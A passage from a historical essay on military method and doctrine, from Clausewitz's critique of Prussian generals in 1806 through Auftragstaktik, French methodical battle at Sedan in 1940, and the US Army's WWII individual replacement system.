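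The retreat did more damage than the battles. Several fortresses surrendered with little or no resistance, and Davout's troops entered Berlin on 25 October. Hohenlohe surrendered the largest remaining force at Prenzlau on 28 October, and Blücher, the last important commander in the field, surrendered on 6 November.

### What Clausewitz meant by method

Clausewitz's verdict on the four generals comes at the end of a chapter that mostly defends drill and routine. He begins the chapter by distinguishing method from law and principle. A law allows no exceptions. A principle, such as not sending cavalry against unbroken infantry except in an emergency, gives only the spirit of a law, and the person acting has to judge when it applies. A method is a way of acting that an army selects from several possible ones and then repeats.

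A method depends on the cases it covers being essentially alike. Some will always differ, so an army should design the method for the most probable cases. Clausewitz says that such a method expresses an "average truth", and that constant use turns it into something like a mechanical skill, so that people get the right result almost without thinking.

Clausewitz gives several reasons why armies cannot do without methods. Commanders rarely know what the enemy is doing, so they act on guesswork. Even when they do know, they seldom have time to work out a response to each circumstance. An army also needs many junior officers, not all of whom can be expected to have mature judgement. A method supports these officers and keeps them from extravagant ideas in a field where experience comes through heavy losses. Repetition also gives troops a readiness and precision that "makes the machine move easier".

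Clausewitz thought the use of method should shrink as rank rises, until it disappears at the top. He compares small actions to a field of stalks, which a man can mow without looking at each one, and great decisions to large trees, which he must fell one by one according to how they lean. The reasoning is partly statistical. If a routine suits nine situations out of ten, an army that uses it to post a thousand pickets will place about a hundred badly, but the other nine hundred can make up for most of the harm. A commander who applies an equally good routine to the one great battle of the year has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, with no other battles that could make up for the mistake.

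Clausewitz qualified the rule, because the kind of task matters rather than the rank itself. A general who keeps a constant order of battle limits his own choices as well as his subordinates', and sometimes he is right to do so. But Clausewitz thought ready-made plans for whole campaigns were worthless.

Clausewitz blamed the poor state of military theory for the high command's use of methods. Practical men found the theorists' books contradictory and ignored them, relying instead on their own experience and the example of famous commanders. Frederick's generals therefore copied the oblique order, the generals of the French Revolution copied wide turning movements, and Napoleon's marshals copied his massed attacks. Each method had suited the wars that produced it, but it lasted too long because circumstances changed so gradually that nobody noticed. Clausewitz wanted theory to supply the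 criticism that would expose outdated methods in time.

### Habituation to war

Clausewitz thought that only habituation to war could reduce the friction caused by danger, exertion and bad information. In his account, habit strengthens the body against exertion, the mind against danger and the judgement against first impressions, but no general can instil it in his army immediately.

Clausewitz thought peacetime exercises were a weak substitute for experience of war but still worth holding, because a soldier who has met a shock even once is already half familiar with it. He thought long marches in peacetime should train the mind more than the body, because a young soldier in his first campaign tends to take extreme fatigue as a sign that his superiors have blundered, and loses heart. He also advised states long at peace to recruit a few foreign officers with recent experience of war, or to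 send some of their own officers to serve abroad.

The Prussians' lack of habituation to war is a second possible explanation of 1806, and it does not depend on the oblique order. Prussia had made peace with France in April 1795, whereas Napoleon's soldiers had beaten Austria and Russia at Austerlitz less than a year before Jena. Few ordinary Prussian soldiers can have had comparable experience. Their equipment also suggests how poorly peacetime routine prepared them for war. According to the encyclopedia article *Napoleonic Campaigns*, most of the muskets dated from the Seven Years' War, and constant polishing had worn the barrels so thin that the army forbade full charges at target practice.

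The senior officers, however, did have experience, and it misled them. Hohenlohe had fought the French in the 1790s. He boasted that he had beaten them in more than sixty engagements and would beat Napoleon too if he had a free hand. He changed his mind in early 1806, when French troops occupied his lands in southern Germany and he could study them up close, and he warned the king not to underestimate them. His earlier service had hardened him to war, but it had also led him to expect a weaker enemy. Clausewitz's chapter on habituation does not discuss this danger.

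### Did they attack in the oblique order?

The best check on Clausewitz is Rüchel's own report, written for the commission in July 1808. He says he attacked in echelons, with the parts of his line staggered like steps and the centre leading. He chose this formation because the ground widened as he advanced, so both his flanks needed protection, and because he hoped the remains of Hohenlohe's army would join in. As the centre rushed forward, a large gap opened between it and the right wing. Rüchel saw French cavalry close by and had no second line, so he turned some of his infantry to cover the gap with crossfire.

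Rüchel held back both wings, whereas Frederick's oblique order held back only one, so Clausewitz was right that Rüchel used a formal manoeuvre of the old school but imprecise about which one. Rüchel was defending his reputation in his account, but he had little to gain from misreporting which part of his line went first. He was proud of how fast his men had formed up, and wrote that even Napoleon had acknowledged it. The drill still worked, and discipline broke down only after the attack had failed. Rüchel then had to send cavalry to cut at the stragglers before the infantry would re-form.

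The evidence is thinner for the other three generals. Neither History of War nor Napoleon & Empire describes Tauentzien's or Grawert's attack as oblique. Tauentzien held a position, counter-attacked and withdrew. The odds and the lack of support are enough to explain the prince's defeat at Saalfeld, whatever formation he chose. *Marshal Jean Lannes in the Battles of Saalfeld, Pultusk, and Friedland* (Everson, 1994) treats the battle as an example of how Lannes combined infantry, cavalry and artillery.

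Friedrich von Holtzendorff, a general Clausewitz leaves out, made the clearest oblique attack of the day. He commanded about 5,000 men on the Prussian left. He marched towards the sound of the guns, met part of Marshal Soult's corps, and attacked with his right wing leading and his left held back. The French commander sent hidden light infantry against the Prussian left. Holtzendorff retreated, and his infantry played little further part in the battle.

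Clausewitz was at Auerstedt on the day of the battle of Jena, as aide to Prince August of Prussia, so he did not see the attacks he condemned. He was also a pupil of Scharnhorst, who had pressed for reform before the war, and a harsh portrait of the old generals strengthened the reformers' case. His charge that all four used the oblique order seems exaggerated. His broader point about method fits Vierzehnheiligen much better. Platoon volleys suited the most probable case in Frederick's wars, an enemy standing upright in a line. Grawert's men kept firing them correctly for a long time, even though their enemy was skirmishers behind a hedge.

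### Divided command, numbers and the French corps

Clausewitz had complained in September about disagreements among the generals, and these continued on 5 and 6 October, when the king held a council of war in Erfurt with ten generals, staff officers and ministers. Hohenlohe wanted to advance east of the Saale, and Brunswick wanted to take up a position west of it. Scharnhorst argued that carrying out a plan with energy mattered more than which plan they chose. The council reached no clear decision, and the army remained dispersed.

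Hohenlohe-Schillingsfürst attributes much of this to Brunswick's jealousy. The duke had already taken ten battalions, 25 squadrons and three batteries from Hohenlohe. When Hohenlohe protested, Brunswick replied that a commander like him could beat the enemy even without an army. Hohenlohe-Schillingsfürst belonged to the general's family and wrote to clear the general's name, so his judgement of Brunswick should be treated with caution. But he cites Clausewitz for the suspicion that Brunswick kept Rüchel at a distance to stop Hohenlohe from starting a major battle. If Clausewitz believed this, he too thought the defeat had causes other than method.

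Numbers alone do not explain the Prussian defeat at Jena. The encyclopedia article *Jena, Battle of* gives 96,000 French against 38,000 Prussians and says that the Prussians fought well on the whole. But that ratio of about 2.5 to 1 applies only to the afternoon. It was about 1.2 to 1 in the early morning, and even around midday Napoleon had only some 30,000 men ready to fight. Hohenlohe decided to stand still, which gave the French time to build up their advantage. At Auerstedt, the Prussians lost despite having more than twice as many men as Davout.

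The organization of the French army explains more of the defeat. *Testing the Narrative of Prussian Decline* (Soefje, 2021) treats the army corps, a body of infantry, cavalry and artillery that could march and fight on its own, as the decisive change of the period. Napoleon could spread his corps out to move quickly and find food, and whichever one met the enemy could hold on until others arrived. In effect, the French had made their largest units interchangeable. Lannes opened the battle at Jena and Davout fought alone at Auerstedt, though Napoleon had not planned either battle that way.

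The Prussians tried to catch up too late. Scharnhorst recommended combined-arms divisions, smaller formations of the same kind, soon after he entered Prussian service in 1801, but the king saw no need for them. Soefje (2025) explains in *Battle of Jena* that the king approved them in 1806, after the campaign had begun. The army had to reorganize on the march, which caused much confusion. The new system probably increased friction at first, because officers had to learn it while fighting Napoleon.

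### Had the army declined?

Many historians have said that the Prussian army of 1806 kept Frederick's forms after they had lost their value. Clausewitz's chapter supports this view, and later German soldiers shared it. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff from 1891, remarked that Frederick's successors could reproduce his army but not Frederick himself, and that they faced Napoleon instead of the mediocre generals Frederick had beaten.

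Other historians doubt that the army had declined much. Showalter, in *Hubertusberg to Auerstädt*, attributes its cautious record against revolutionary France to Prussia's policy of taking only a limited part in that war. Hallmark, in *The Prusso-Saxon Army and the Battles of Jena and Auerstädt*, argues that the soldiers of 1806 fought well enough and that their tactics were less outdated than critics say.

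Soefje tests the idea of decline on two battles in the Rhineland. At Pirmasens on 14 September 1793, about 15,000 French attacked in columns against 7,000 to 9,000 Prussians in line. Prussian musketry and artillery broke the columns. The French lost 4,000 men, half of them prisoners, and the Prussians lost about 200. At Kaiserslautern, from 28 to 30 November, about 26,000 Prussians beat 30,000 French. The Prussians lost 1,300 men and the French lost 3,000.

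Both were defensive battles against a French army that was still learning to coordinate its attacks, and Soefje admits that two cases cannot settle the question. But they make the Prussian generals of 1806 easier to understand, since their method had worked against the French only thirteen years earlier. In the meantime the French had reorganized and Napoleon had taken command. Soefje's evidence therefore counts against the view that the Prussian army had stagnated since 1763, but it fits Clausewitz's account of how a method goes out of date. Their earlier success gave the Prussians good reason to keep their tactics, and it also made it harder for them to notice when that reason no longer applied.

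Some Prussian officers had noticed the problems before the war of 1806, and Soefje shows that all the reforms of 1807 to 1813 had already been discussed by then. In 1804 Hermann von Boyen won an essay competition of the Military Society in Berlin with a proposal to train the third rank of every battalion as skirmishers. Men in the third rank could hardly use their muskets well from behind two other ranks anyway. The king had approved a new general staff in November 1803. But the reformers were never a majority of the officer corps, and they had to persuade colleagues who remembered beating the French.

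### The regulation of 1812

After the defeat the king had a commission and regimental tribunals examine the conduct of every officer, about 7,000 men. The reformers around Scharnhorst enlarged the light infantry, kept the combined-arms organization and tried to create a national army. They also rewrote the drill, and Clausewitz, by then a major on the General Staff, sat on the committee that compiled the new infantry regulation.

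The *Exerzir-Reglement für die Infanterie der Königlich-Preußischen Armee*, published in Berlin in 1812, has 131 pages, less than a quarter the length of the broader regulation of 1726. It assigned skirmishing to the third rank, as Boyen had proposed. Hofschroer (2012), in *Prussian Line Infantry 1792–1815*, describes the wider change in tactics. In 1792 a battalion usually fought in a line three ranks deep and tried to overwhelm the enemy with fire before it charged. By 1815 the preferred formation was eight to twelve ranks deep. Skirmishers and artillery did most of the shooting, while the formed troops supported them and made the decisive bayonet attack.

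The reformers kept drill. Recruits still learned fixed movements on fixed commands, and the regulation, like its predecessors, was meant to make the whole army fight in the same way. It may have been more demanding for the men, since skirmishers had to use their own judgement and battalions had to change between line, column and open order. The Strategy Bridge's *A Portrait of Carl von Clausewitz as a Senior Officer* notes that the regulation required long training and experienced officers and sergeants. Prussia was short of both in the wars of 1813 to 1815. Its drafted troops had served four months on average when they reached the front, and many officers of the territorial reserve were schoolteachers or civil servants.

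With some changes, the regulation stayed in use until 1843. Clausewitz wanted to add a field manual that would tell inexperienced officers what to do in the most common situations. In an 1825 memorandum, which The Strategy Bridge translates, he called such an up-to-date method the best thing an army could receive. He doubted that the army would learn from a fourteen-day exercise what it had failed to learn in years of war. He also distrusted committees, whose members hold back and agree too early. He proposed that five or six officers with different backgrounds, and therefore different biases, first write separate drafts, from which a commission would then draw one common text.

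## From common movements to common doctrine, 1866 to 1940

Clausewitz's committee wrote its regulation for muzzle-loading muskets, which soldiers normally loaded standing up. By 1866 the Prussian infantry had a rifle that loaded at the breech, the rear end of the barrel. A soldier could lie behind a bank and fire it several times as fast as an enemy could fire a muzzle-loader. At Königgrätz on 3 July that year, Austrian infantry charged Prussians armed with this rifle in dense columns. Austria lost about 44,000 soldiers, many of them taken prisoner, and Prussia lost about 9,000.

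Rifles kept improving. *Infantry Doctrine-3*, an article on a website about the German army of 1914, describes how Germany began in the second half of the 1880s to replace its single-shot rifles with magazine rifles, which hold several cartridges. The French Lebel and the German Model 1888 also used smokeless powder. *Infantry Doctrine-4* says that dense lines and columns had still been workable when smoke covered the battlefield, but would lead to disastrous losses against these rifles.

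Infantry could survive such fire only by spreading out, but then their officers could no longer direct them. A German company of 250 men in three close ranks formed a front of about 60 metres, which would grow to almost 750 metres if the men stood in a single line three metres apart. A captain could not make himself heard over that distance in a firefight, and men lying in ditches could not see his signals. Armies kept close-order drill for parades, marches and discipline, but they needed something else to make dispersed men act together.

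### St Privat, 18 August 1870

The Prussian Guard, the king's elite corps, learned this near Metz during the Franco-Prussian War. Chemins de mémoire's *The Battle of Saint-Privat* puts the armies at 285,000 Germans and 125,000 French. Marshal Canrobert's corps held the village of St Privat, at the top of a long, bare slope. At about five in the afternoon, Prince August of Württemberg ordered the Guard to take the village without waiting for the Saxon corps that was marching round the French flank.

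French Chassepot rifles began hitting the attackers at 1,200 metres, about twice the useful range of the Prussian needle gun. At 80 metres a minute, a guardsman needed seven and a half minutes to cross the ground where the French could shoot him and he could not shoot back. At six shots a minute, a defender could fire 45 rounds in that time.

*The Development of Infantry Doctrine* gives figures of 30,000 attackers and 8,000 casualties in three hours, a loss of 27 per cent. The Guard had carried out intricate manoeuvres in its prescribed order before starting up the slope, so poor drill did not cause the losses. On the slope the dense formations broke up into loose firing lines, which lay down and waited. The village fell that evening, after German guns had battered it and the Saxons had arrived on the flank.

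The military writer Fritz Hoenig called the assault a pointless slaughter that did little more than empty the defenders' ammunition pouches. Other officers admired the attack, and it became a standard of martial conduct. The battle had shown that dense formations suffered very heavy losses, but it also gave the German army a heroic story about attacking in them.

A French colonel, Charles Ardant du Picq, died of wounds at Metz that same week. In *Battle Studies*, published after his death, he asked what keeps a man fighting once his officers and most of his comrades cannot see him. In the dense ranks of antiquity, soldiers watched one another. Modern fire scattered them, so each man fought more or less alone and had many chances to lie down and stay there. Ardant du Picq thought only long acquaintance could make up for the loss of mutual observation. In his best-known example, four brave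 men who are strangers will not dare to attack a lion, but four less brave men who know and trust one another will.

Faszcza, a historian who has studied his writings, notes that he opposed strict discipline and favoured internal cohesion and personal initiative. His evidence was slight, since he relied on ancient historians, his own service and a questionnaire that few officers answered. But if he was right, dispersion, which made uniform movements less useful, also made it harder to treat soldiers as interchangeable.

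### The dispute over a standard attack

After 1871 German officers argued about whether the infantry should have one prescribed form of attack. One contribution, *Studies on the New Tactics of Infantry*, complained that tactical writers had turned from textbooks to controversy that was "not always quite to the point". General von Scherff and Colonel von Boguslawski led the supporters of a standard attack, whom the blogger joerookery (2024) calls *Normaltaktiker*. General von Schlichting led their opponents.

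Supporters of a standard attack pointed to the attacks of 1870, in which dispersed companies had mixed with one another, men had drifted away from their officers, and lines that lay down had been hard to get moving again. A standard attack would fix the distances between the firing line, the supports behind it and the reserve, and set when each moved forward. They argued that this would give frightened men a practised routine to fall back on and let neighbouring battalions know what to expect of each other. Reservists, who had little time to train, could learn one pattern thoroughly.

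Schlichting thought the firing line had become too thin for this. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* describes his argument that company officers could no longer control their platoons tightly, so modern combat made independent small units unavoidable. He thought a superior should give each unit a clearly defined task and avoid detailed orders that would limit junior leaders. His side also objected that ground and enemies vary, and that a single form would become a display for inspections. Clausewitz had wanted officers to rely less on fixed methods as they rose in rank, but Schlichting wanted captains as well as generals to be free to choose their methods.

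The infantry regulation of 1888 mostly adopted Schlichting's position. It kept a few close-order movements but prescribed no standard attack, and it let leaders choose formations to suit the task and the ground. This principle later became known as *Auftragstaktik*, usually translated as mission command. A superior states what he wants done and why, and the subordinate decides how to do it.

The regulation did not end the dispute. The word *Auftragstaktik* appeared only in the 1890s, alongside several rival terms, and the Australian Army Research Centre describes its introduction as controversial and not a natural growth of Prussian tradition. In March 1902 Lieutenant Colonel von Lindenau of the Great General Staff lectured in Berlin on the Boer War, in which British infantry had attacked in dense formations without enough covering fire. *Infantry Doctrine-5* reports his observation that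 those formations complied perfectly with the German manuals and that German troops practised them in most manoeuvres. Because the regulation let officers choose their tactics, they could still attack as their predecessors had at St Privat.

### Training officers to judge alike

A general who does not prescribe his subordinates' methods needs some other reason to expect that their decisions will fit together. To make this likely, the Germans gave a small group of officers the same education and placed them throughout the army. Candidates sat a competitive examination for the War Academy in Berlin and studied there for three years. The best joined the General Staff, then alternated between staff posts and service with troops. Every corps had a chief of staff from this group, who advised the commander and drafted his orders.

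Much of the training consisted of problems without a fixed solution. An instructor gave an officer a map, a task and incomplete reports, and the officer had to write his orders within a set time. In war games, an umpire worked out what happened next, and the players later discussed their decisions. Schuurman (2019) lists several German works from the 1870s on such games, including one by Julius Verdy du Vernois, who wanted an experienced umpire to decide outcomes instead of dice and tables. After hundreds of such problems, an officer knew what his colleagues would consider important, even when he would have chosen differently.

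*The myth and reality of German warfare* (Gross, 2016) traces how generations of general staff officers learned this shared operational thinking, which was meant to save Germany from a long war on several fronts. The most striking example came in August 1914, when Russia invaded East Prussia. Max Hoffmann, a staff officer there, arranged to move a corps by rail against the southern of the two Russian armies. Erich Ludendorff, the newly appointed chief of staff, was still in Koblenz, on the other side of Germany, when he sent orders for much the same move. This was an easy case, though, because German officers had studied such an invasion in peacetime exercises and the railways left few alternatives.

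Two weeks later, at the Marne, the same education did not prevent a serious failure. General von Kluck turned his army west to meet a French attack on his flank, and a gap of about 40 kilometres opened between his army and General von Bülow's. Each move made sense to the headquarters that ordered it, but the two armies had different information and poor communications, and the French and British advanced into the gap. In a series on the failings of *Auftragstaktik*, joerookery faults the chief of staff for staying in his headquarters at the climax of the battle instead of driving to the armies to take control.

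Gross, in *Development of Operational Thinking in the German Army*, likewise concludes that *Auftragstaktik* did not work quite the way its admirers imagine. Common training can lead two officers to the same answer only if they are looking at roughly the same problem.

### British platoons, 1917 and 1918

The British army had to create common judgement quickly. It had grown from a small professional force into a mass army in two years, and most of its platoon commanders were wartime officers. Its infantry had also acquired light machine guns, hand grenades and rifle grenades, and different units organized these weapons in different ways.

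In February 1917 the General Staff issued a manual, SS 143, *Instructions for the Training of Platoons for Offensive Action*. The Long, Long Trail's *Infantry platoons in offensive action* traces it to the lessons of the Somme. The manual divided the platoon into four sections, one each for rifles, hand grenades, rifle grenades and the Lewis gun, a light machine gun. When a strongpoint stopped the platoon, the Lewis gunners and rifle grenadiers fired at it while the other two sections moved around its sides. The organization and general method were the same everywhere, but the lieutenant chose the route and the timing. The U.S. War Department reprinted the manual under the same title in 1917.

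Common doctrine spread unevenly. The historian Sanders Marble finds that in 1916 many units treated doctrinal pamphlets as advice, not instructions. Headquarters became much more assertive in 1917 and 1918 because the Somme had shown the need for more uniform training, though it also kept looking for new tactical ideas to pass on. Several people were working on the platoon at once. While Arthur Solly-Flood drafted what became SS 143, the Fourth Army circulated its own scheme in December 1916. MikeMeech (2020) found a copy in the war diary of the Guards Division.

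In a discussion that Davies (2017) began on the same online forum, one contributor quotes the war diary of the 1/4th Sussex, which reorganized its platoons along the lines of SS 143 in July 1917, five months after the manual was published. Davies notes that the 74th Division replaced the rifle grenade section with snipers. These are scattered cases, and a diary entry about reorganization is not evidence of how the platoons then fought. But they show that a division felt free to change even the platoon's basic structure.

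In January 1917 headquarters set up a training directorate under Solly-Flood to coordinate and standardize instruction, but armies and corps still ran their own schools, which did not all teach the same things. In July 1918 Lieutenant General Ivor Maxse, who was highly regarded as a trainer of troops, became Inspector General of Training. He and his inspectors toured units, tried to bring the schools into line and issued leaflets short enough for a busy platoon commander to read. The war ended four months later, and for most of that time the divisions he wanted to train were attacking. British infantry fought well in those attacks, but they had excellent artillery support and faced a tired enemy, so the victories are weak evidence of how much Maxse contributed.

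Like the British, the German army was trying to impose common defensive tactics while still learning what those tactics ought to be. It suffered some 1.2 million casualties in 1916, and that November the high command called for regular assessments of each division's fitness for battle, according to *New German Defensive Tactics in 1916-1917*. The article cites Robert Foley's suggestion that the main source of the new doctrine was circulated reports that units had written after an action.

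### The methodical battle

The French army came out of the First World War with a method that had worked. After a disastrous offensive in April 1917, Philippe Pétain took command and stopped trying to break through the German front. Rafuse (2021), in *One Approach, Two Results*, describes the attacks he ordered instead:

1. Heavy artillery destroyed as much of the enemy's front line as possible.
2. Infantry advanced on a broad front behind a rolling barrage, a curtain of shells that moved forward at a planned pace.
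3. The infantry halted at a line that headquarters had chosen in advance, within range of its own guns, and beat off counterattacks.
4. The heavy guns moved up for the next attack.

Pétain summed it up by saying that the artillery conquers positions and the infantry occupies them. These attacks succeeded in late 1917 and again in 1918, when they were part of a larger series.

Between the wars the French took this further with the *bataille conduite*, or methodical battle. The historian Robert Doughty, whom Rafuse quotes, describes units advancing "obediently" from one phase line to the next on a strict timetable. A phase line is a line on the map that every unit must reach before any of them goes further. The system coordinated divisions in roughly the way the Dutch countermarch had coordinated ranks of musketeers.

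It was also just as vulnerable to delay. Suppose an attack has four phases, and five regiments must reach each phase line before the barrage moves on. If each regiment arrives on time nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five are on time in 59 per cent of phases, and the whole attack runs to schedule only 12 per cent of the time. A planner can allow for this by adding long pauses, but the enemy can use them.

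The French had good reasons to accept that drawback. A war of exhaustion suited them because they expected to fight alongside allies with greater resources than Germany. From 1929 conscripts served only one year, and generals doubted that reserve sergeants could lead small groups without close direction. According to Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat*, French leaders also believed that new weapons had strengthened the defender by making the battlefield deadlier.

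French doctrine was less uniform than this outline suggests. Passmore (2026) shows in *Au contact* that officers argued about it throughout the period. The revised instructions of 1936 kept methodical preparation for attacks on solid fronts but gave priority to "sudden and brutal action" against an enemy who had not yet settled in. In a debate in the infantry's journal, most respondents thought a young lieutenant could not direct a whole platoon by whistle, voice and gesture. The manuals of 1938 and 1939 gave small groups more freedom, but many reservists had trained under older rules.

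### Sedan, May 1940

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940. Three days later General Heinz Guderian's armoured corps crossed the river Meuse at Sedan after hours of bombing. French doctrine called for troops to seal off a breach first and counterattack once they had prepared properly.

At seven that evening General Lafontaine, commander of the 55th Division, received two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for a counterattack. According to Weapons and Warfare, he issued the order nine hours later. His training made him reluctant to attack before coordinating infantry and artillery, communications were faulty, and fleeing soldiers clogged the roads. Meanwhile the Germans were ferrying tanks across the river. The French tanks attacked at dawn and did well until enough German tanks arrived to overwhelm them. Chemins de mémoire records that one tank battalion retreated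 after two hours of fighting while others stood ready and received no orders.

The 55th Division had already begun to panic the previous evening around the village of Bulson. Porch (2022), in *Defeat and Division*, argues that soldiers panic in many wars and that this episode does not show that the French lacked the will to fight. The panic mattered because of where it happened. The neighbouring 71st Division largely dissolved the next day, after its commander moved his post back and lost touch with his men.

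A stronger counterattack was still possible on 14 May. Guderian had turned two of his three armoured divisions west and left only one to guard his southern flank. General Flavigny had the French 3rd Armoured Division there, but it was less than two months old and short of radios and fuel carriers, and it had never manoeuvred as a whole. After several postponements Flavigny cancelled the attack and spread the tanks along a 12-mile front. Their crews fought well around Stonne over the following days, but by then Guderian was driving into France behind them.

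Doughty, whom Rafuse quotes, concludes that France tried to make the Germans fight the kind of war it had prepared for, and had nothing to fall back on if they refused. The nine-hour delay supports this view, since a commander in a hurry might have attacked with whatever he had. The armoured division is a weaker example, because even a bold general would have struggled to use it without enough fuel. A reviewer of Doughty's earlier book, *The Seeds of Disaster*, concludes in History of War that a clear and well-understood doctrine has no value if it is wrong.

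### Plans, reserves and luck

Karl-Heinz Frieser, who wrote the official German history of the campaign, disagrees with much of this. According to the summary on the U.S. Naval Institute's page for *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013), he argues that both armies had sound military systems, that the outcome depended on how they carried out their plans amid friction and the fog of war, and that German victory was not inevitable.

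The Allied plan did a great deal of harm. The best French and British divisions advanced into Belgium and the Netherlands, towards the river Dyle and the town of Breda, while the main German force came through the Ardennes behind them. A review in HistoryNet calls these moves brilliant manoeuvres "for the wrong side". The French Seventh Army, which had been the main reserve, went to Breda, so the high command had no comparable force to send to Sedan once the front broke there.

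The two sides were also very unequal at Sedan itself. The Germans concentrated some of their best units against reserve divisions of the lowest category, which Passmore notes had not served a tour on the Maginot Line. General Huntziger, whose army was responsible for the sector, told the commander-in-chief that such a tour would revive these divisions' warrior spirit, but a few days later he told a critic that they needed no special training.

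On 14 and 15 May, as the front at Sedan was collapsing, French infantry and artillery stopped two German armoured divisions at Gembloux in Belgium. The historian Jeffery Gunsburg, whom Intersec (2024) quotes, considers the battle a legitimate test of the French army's tactical ability. The French had better troops at Gembloux than at Sedan, and the Germans attacked more or less where the French expected them. Doctrine alone cannot explain the defeat, because the same doctrine failed at Sedan and succeeded at Gembloux within two days. But it evidently worked much better when the enemy did what the plan assumed.

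It is harder to judge how much luck mattered. The Quarterly Review, replying to Frieser, objects that it was no accident that German tanks had radios, which let them coordinate quickly and which many French tanks lacked. Guderian had insisted on them. The radios made the opportunity at Sedan easier to exploit, though they did not create it.

### A way of judging or a sequence of steps

These cases suggest that armies can make their units compatible in two ways. They can prescribe a sequence of steps, as the French did with phase lines, so that everyone knows what the others will do and when. Or they can teach a way of judging, as the German General Staff tried to do, so that officers respond to a surprise in ways their colleagues can anticipate. Prescribed steps save a great deal of discussion as long as events follow the plan. When events depart from it, somebody has to notice, report to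 headquarters and wait for new steps, which is roughly how Lafontaine lost the night of 13 May.

The record does not show that teaching judgement is always better. Rafuse points out that the US Marines fought much like the French. Their landing doctrine called for heavy fire, a frontal assault on a wide front and limited objectives within range of the ships' guns. At Tarawa in November 1943, after a bombardment of only three hours on the day of the landing, the Marines took three days and lost over a thousand men killed to capture an island less than three miles long. They concluded that they needed to prepare more methodically. At Kwajalein a few months later, the ships bombarded for two days, and the landing went much faster.

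The Marines could work this way because they chose when to attack and the navy had isolated the island, so the defenders had no reserves to bring up. Pétain's attacks in late 1917 took place under similar conditions. Prescribed steps seem to work best when the attacker controls the timing and has plenty of firepower, but even then the advantage can fade. On larger islands such as Iwo Jima and Okinawa, the Japanese stopped defending the beaches and fought from positions inland, where the bombardment did less harm.

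Initiative without a common plan could fail badly too. In spring 1918 German assault troops pushed further through the Allied lines than anyone had since 1914. Rafuse attributes their eventual failure partly to a high command that valued junior leaders' initiative so highly that it failed to connect their successes to any larger aim. In April 1940 a French captain made a smaller mistake of this kind while leading a raid on a German post that turned out to have been reinforced and mined. According to Passmore, he should have retreated. Instead he improvised a flanking move, which took part of his force into a minefield and left at least ten men dead.

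Mission command also requires subordinates to know the mission. In the winter of 1939–40 the German high command did not tell the generals opposite the Maginot Line whether to expect an attack or prepare one. One of them, Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg, believed in *Auftragstaktik* but complained that the lack of information made it "impossible to act independently in accordance with the demands of the mission".

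Even at Sedan, the German generals did not all agree. Guderian's superior, Ewald von Kleist, at first thought the turn west too risky. Passmore cites Marco Sigg's finding that what people later called *Auftragstaktik* was often plain disobedience by commanders such as Guderian and Erwin Rommel. So the decision that did most to win the campaign depended partly on a general who disagreed with his colleagues.

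Officers who thought alike could also make the same mistakes. Gross relates both Germany's operational successes and its strategic failure to the way its officers approached war. They had learned to seek a quick, decisive victory on the battlefield, and in two world wars they kept seeking one after the chance had gone. A chief of staff from the same school was well placed to understand his commander's plan but unlikely to question the assumption behind it.

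## Replacing soldiers one by one, 1942 to the 1990s

Common doctrine helped officers work with colleagues they had never met, and the US Army of the Second World War expected every private to work with strangers too. It trained men to a common standard, shipped them overseas as individuals and sent each one to whichever unit had a gap. It treated the men themselves as interchangeable, whereas Prussia had drilled its soldiers alike but kept neighbours together through the canton system.

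### The depots

A rifleman reached the front as follows:

1. A training centre in the United States put him through a standard course, which lasted seventeen weeks for most of 1944.
2. He crossed the ocean in a temporary company, which existed only for discipline and paperwork on the journey.
3. He waited in a series of depots, which soldiers called "repple depples".
4. When a division lost men, a depot sent it replacements with the right job classification, and the division shared them out among its companies.

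The army thought it too difficult to ship whole replacement units with their equipment, according to Defense Media Network. It also had few units to spare, since it fielded only 89 divisions and all but two were in combat before Germany surrendered. Replacements in effect became the reserve of the ground forces, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Provision of Enlisted Replacements*.

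The system's main advantage was that all the divisions drew on one pool. Suppose ten divisions each lose 1,000 riflemen in an average month, with a standard deviation of 300, and their losses vary independently. To cover a month two standard deviations worse than average, a division with its own reserve needs 600 spare men, so all ten need 6,000. A common pool needs only about 1,900, because the divisions' bad months rarely coincide. The saving shrinks when a big offensive raises losses in every division at once.

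Early in 1945 General Joseph Stilwell proposed training replacements in squads or platoons already assigned to a particular division, so that men would arrive with comrades. Commanders overseas agreed that this would help the men but objected that it would commit replacements to a division whether or not it needed them. Stilwell dropped the plan.

In May 1943 the War Department expected to need 380,000 infantry replacements in 1944, but it ended up providing about 535,000. By December 1944 the army in Europe was losing about 90,000 men a month in battle, while the ground forces were getting only 53,000 new recruits a month. The army cut the infantry course to fifteen weeks and gave about 100,000 men from the air and service forces six weeks of retraining as infantry. Even so, forecasts early in 1945 showed that the army in Europe would be short of 20,000 to 27,000 riflemen on 1 March, according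 to *End of the Replacement Problem*.

The shortage made the replacements less alike. Some had seventeen weeks of infantry training and others had six, but on paper either filled a vacancy equally well. The War Department knew they differed and asked the theatres to train the six-week men further, but a division in battle could not always do so.

### New men at the front

Four or five months could pass between a soldier's basic training and his arrival in a unit, and he lost fitness, skill and morale on the way. *Forging the Sword* (Towell 2004), a study of how the US Army has filled its units, quotes a post-war army board that called the stream of replacements "a mass of bewildered individuals". Robert Rush, a historian at the army's Center of Military History, thinks delays this long were more typical of the supporting arms than of the infantry.

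Observers and returning veterans reported that casualties were high among replacements who went straight into combat. They blamed poor training, bewilderment and ignorance of how to take cover. Other reports praised new men who had fought extremely well in their first action. None of these accounts compared the casualty rates of replacements and veterans. Companies needed the most replacements when the fighting was worst, so newcomers would have suffered heavily even if they had been as skilled as the veterans. The U.S. Army Center of Military History concludes that a replacement was generally steadier the longer he had spent with his unit before going into action.

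In 1944 the Surgeon General, the army's chief doctor, surveyed divisions in the Mediterranean. He found that a soldier's bond with his comrades did most to keep him going, and that newly assigned men resisted the strain less well. But veterans wore out too, on average after 200 to 240 days of combat. In infantry battalions, the number of psychiatric casualties in a year was often 120 to 150 per cent of the unit's strength.

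The replacement system contributed to this exhaustion, because it let commanders keep a division in the line for months instead of resting it. General Jacob Devers, who wanted divisions relieved after 30 to 40 days, compared feeding replacements into tired divisions to "throwing good money after bad". The army considered giving each division a fourth regiment so that one could always rest, but planners decided that commanders would use it to hold a wider front.

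Some divisions improvised extra training for their replacements. The 83rd gave them a refresher of two and a half days, and the 104th ran a twelve-day course with weapons firing, squad tactics and night manoeuvres. Newcomers could also question their instructors about combat.

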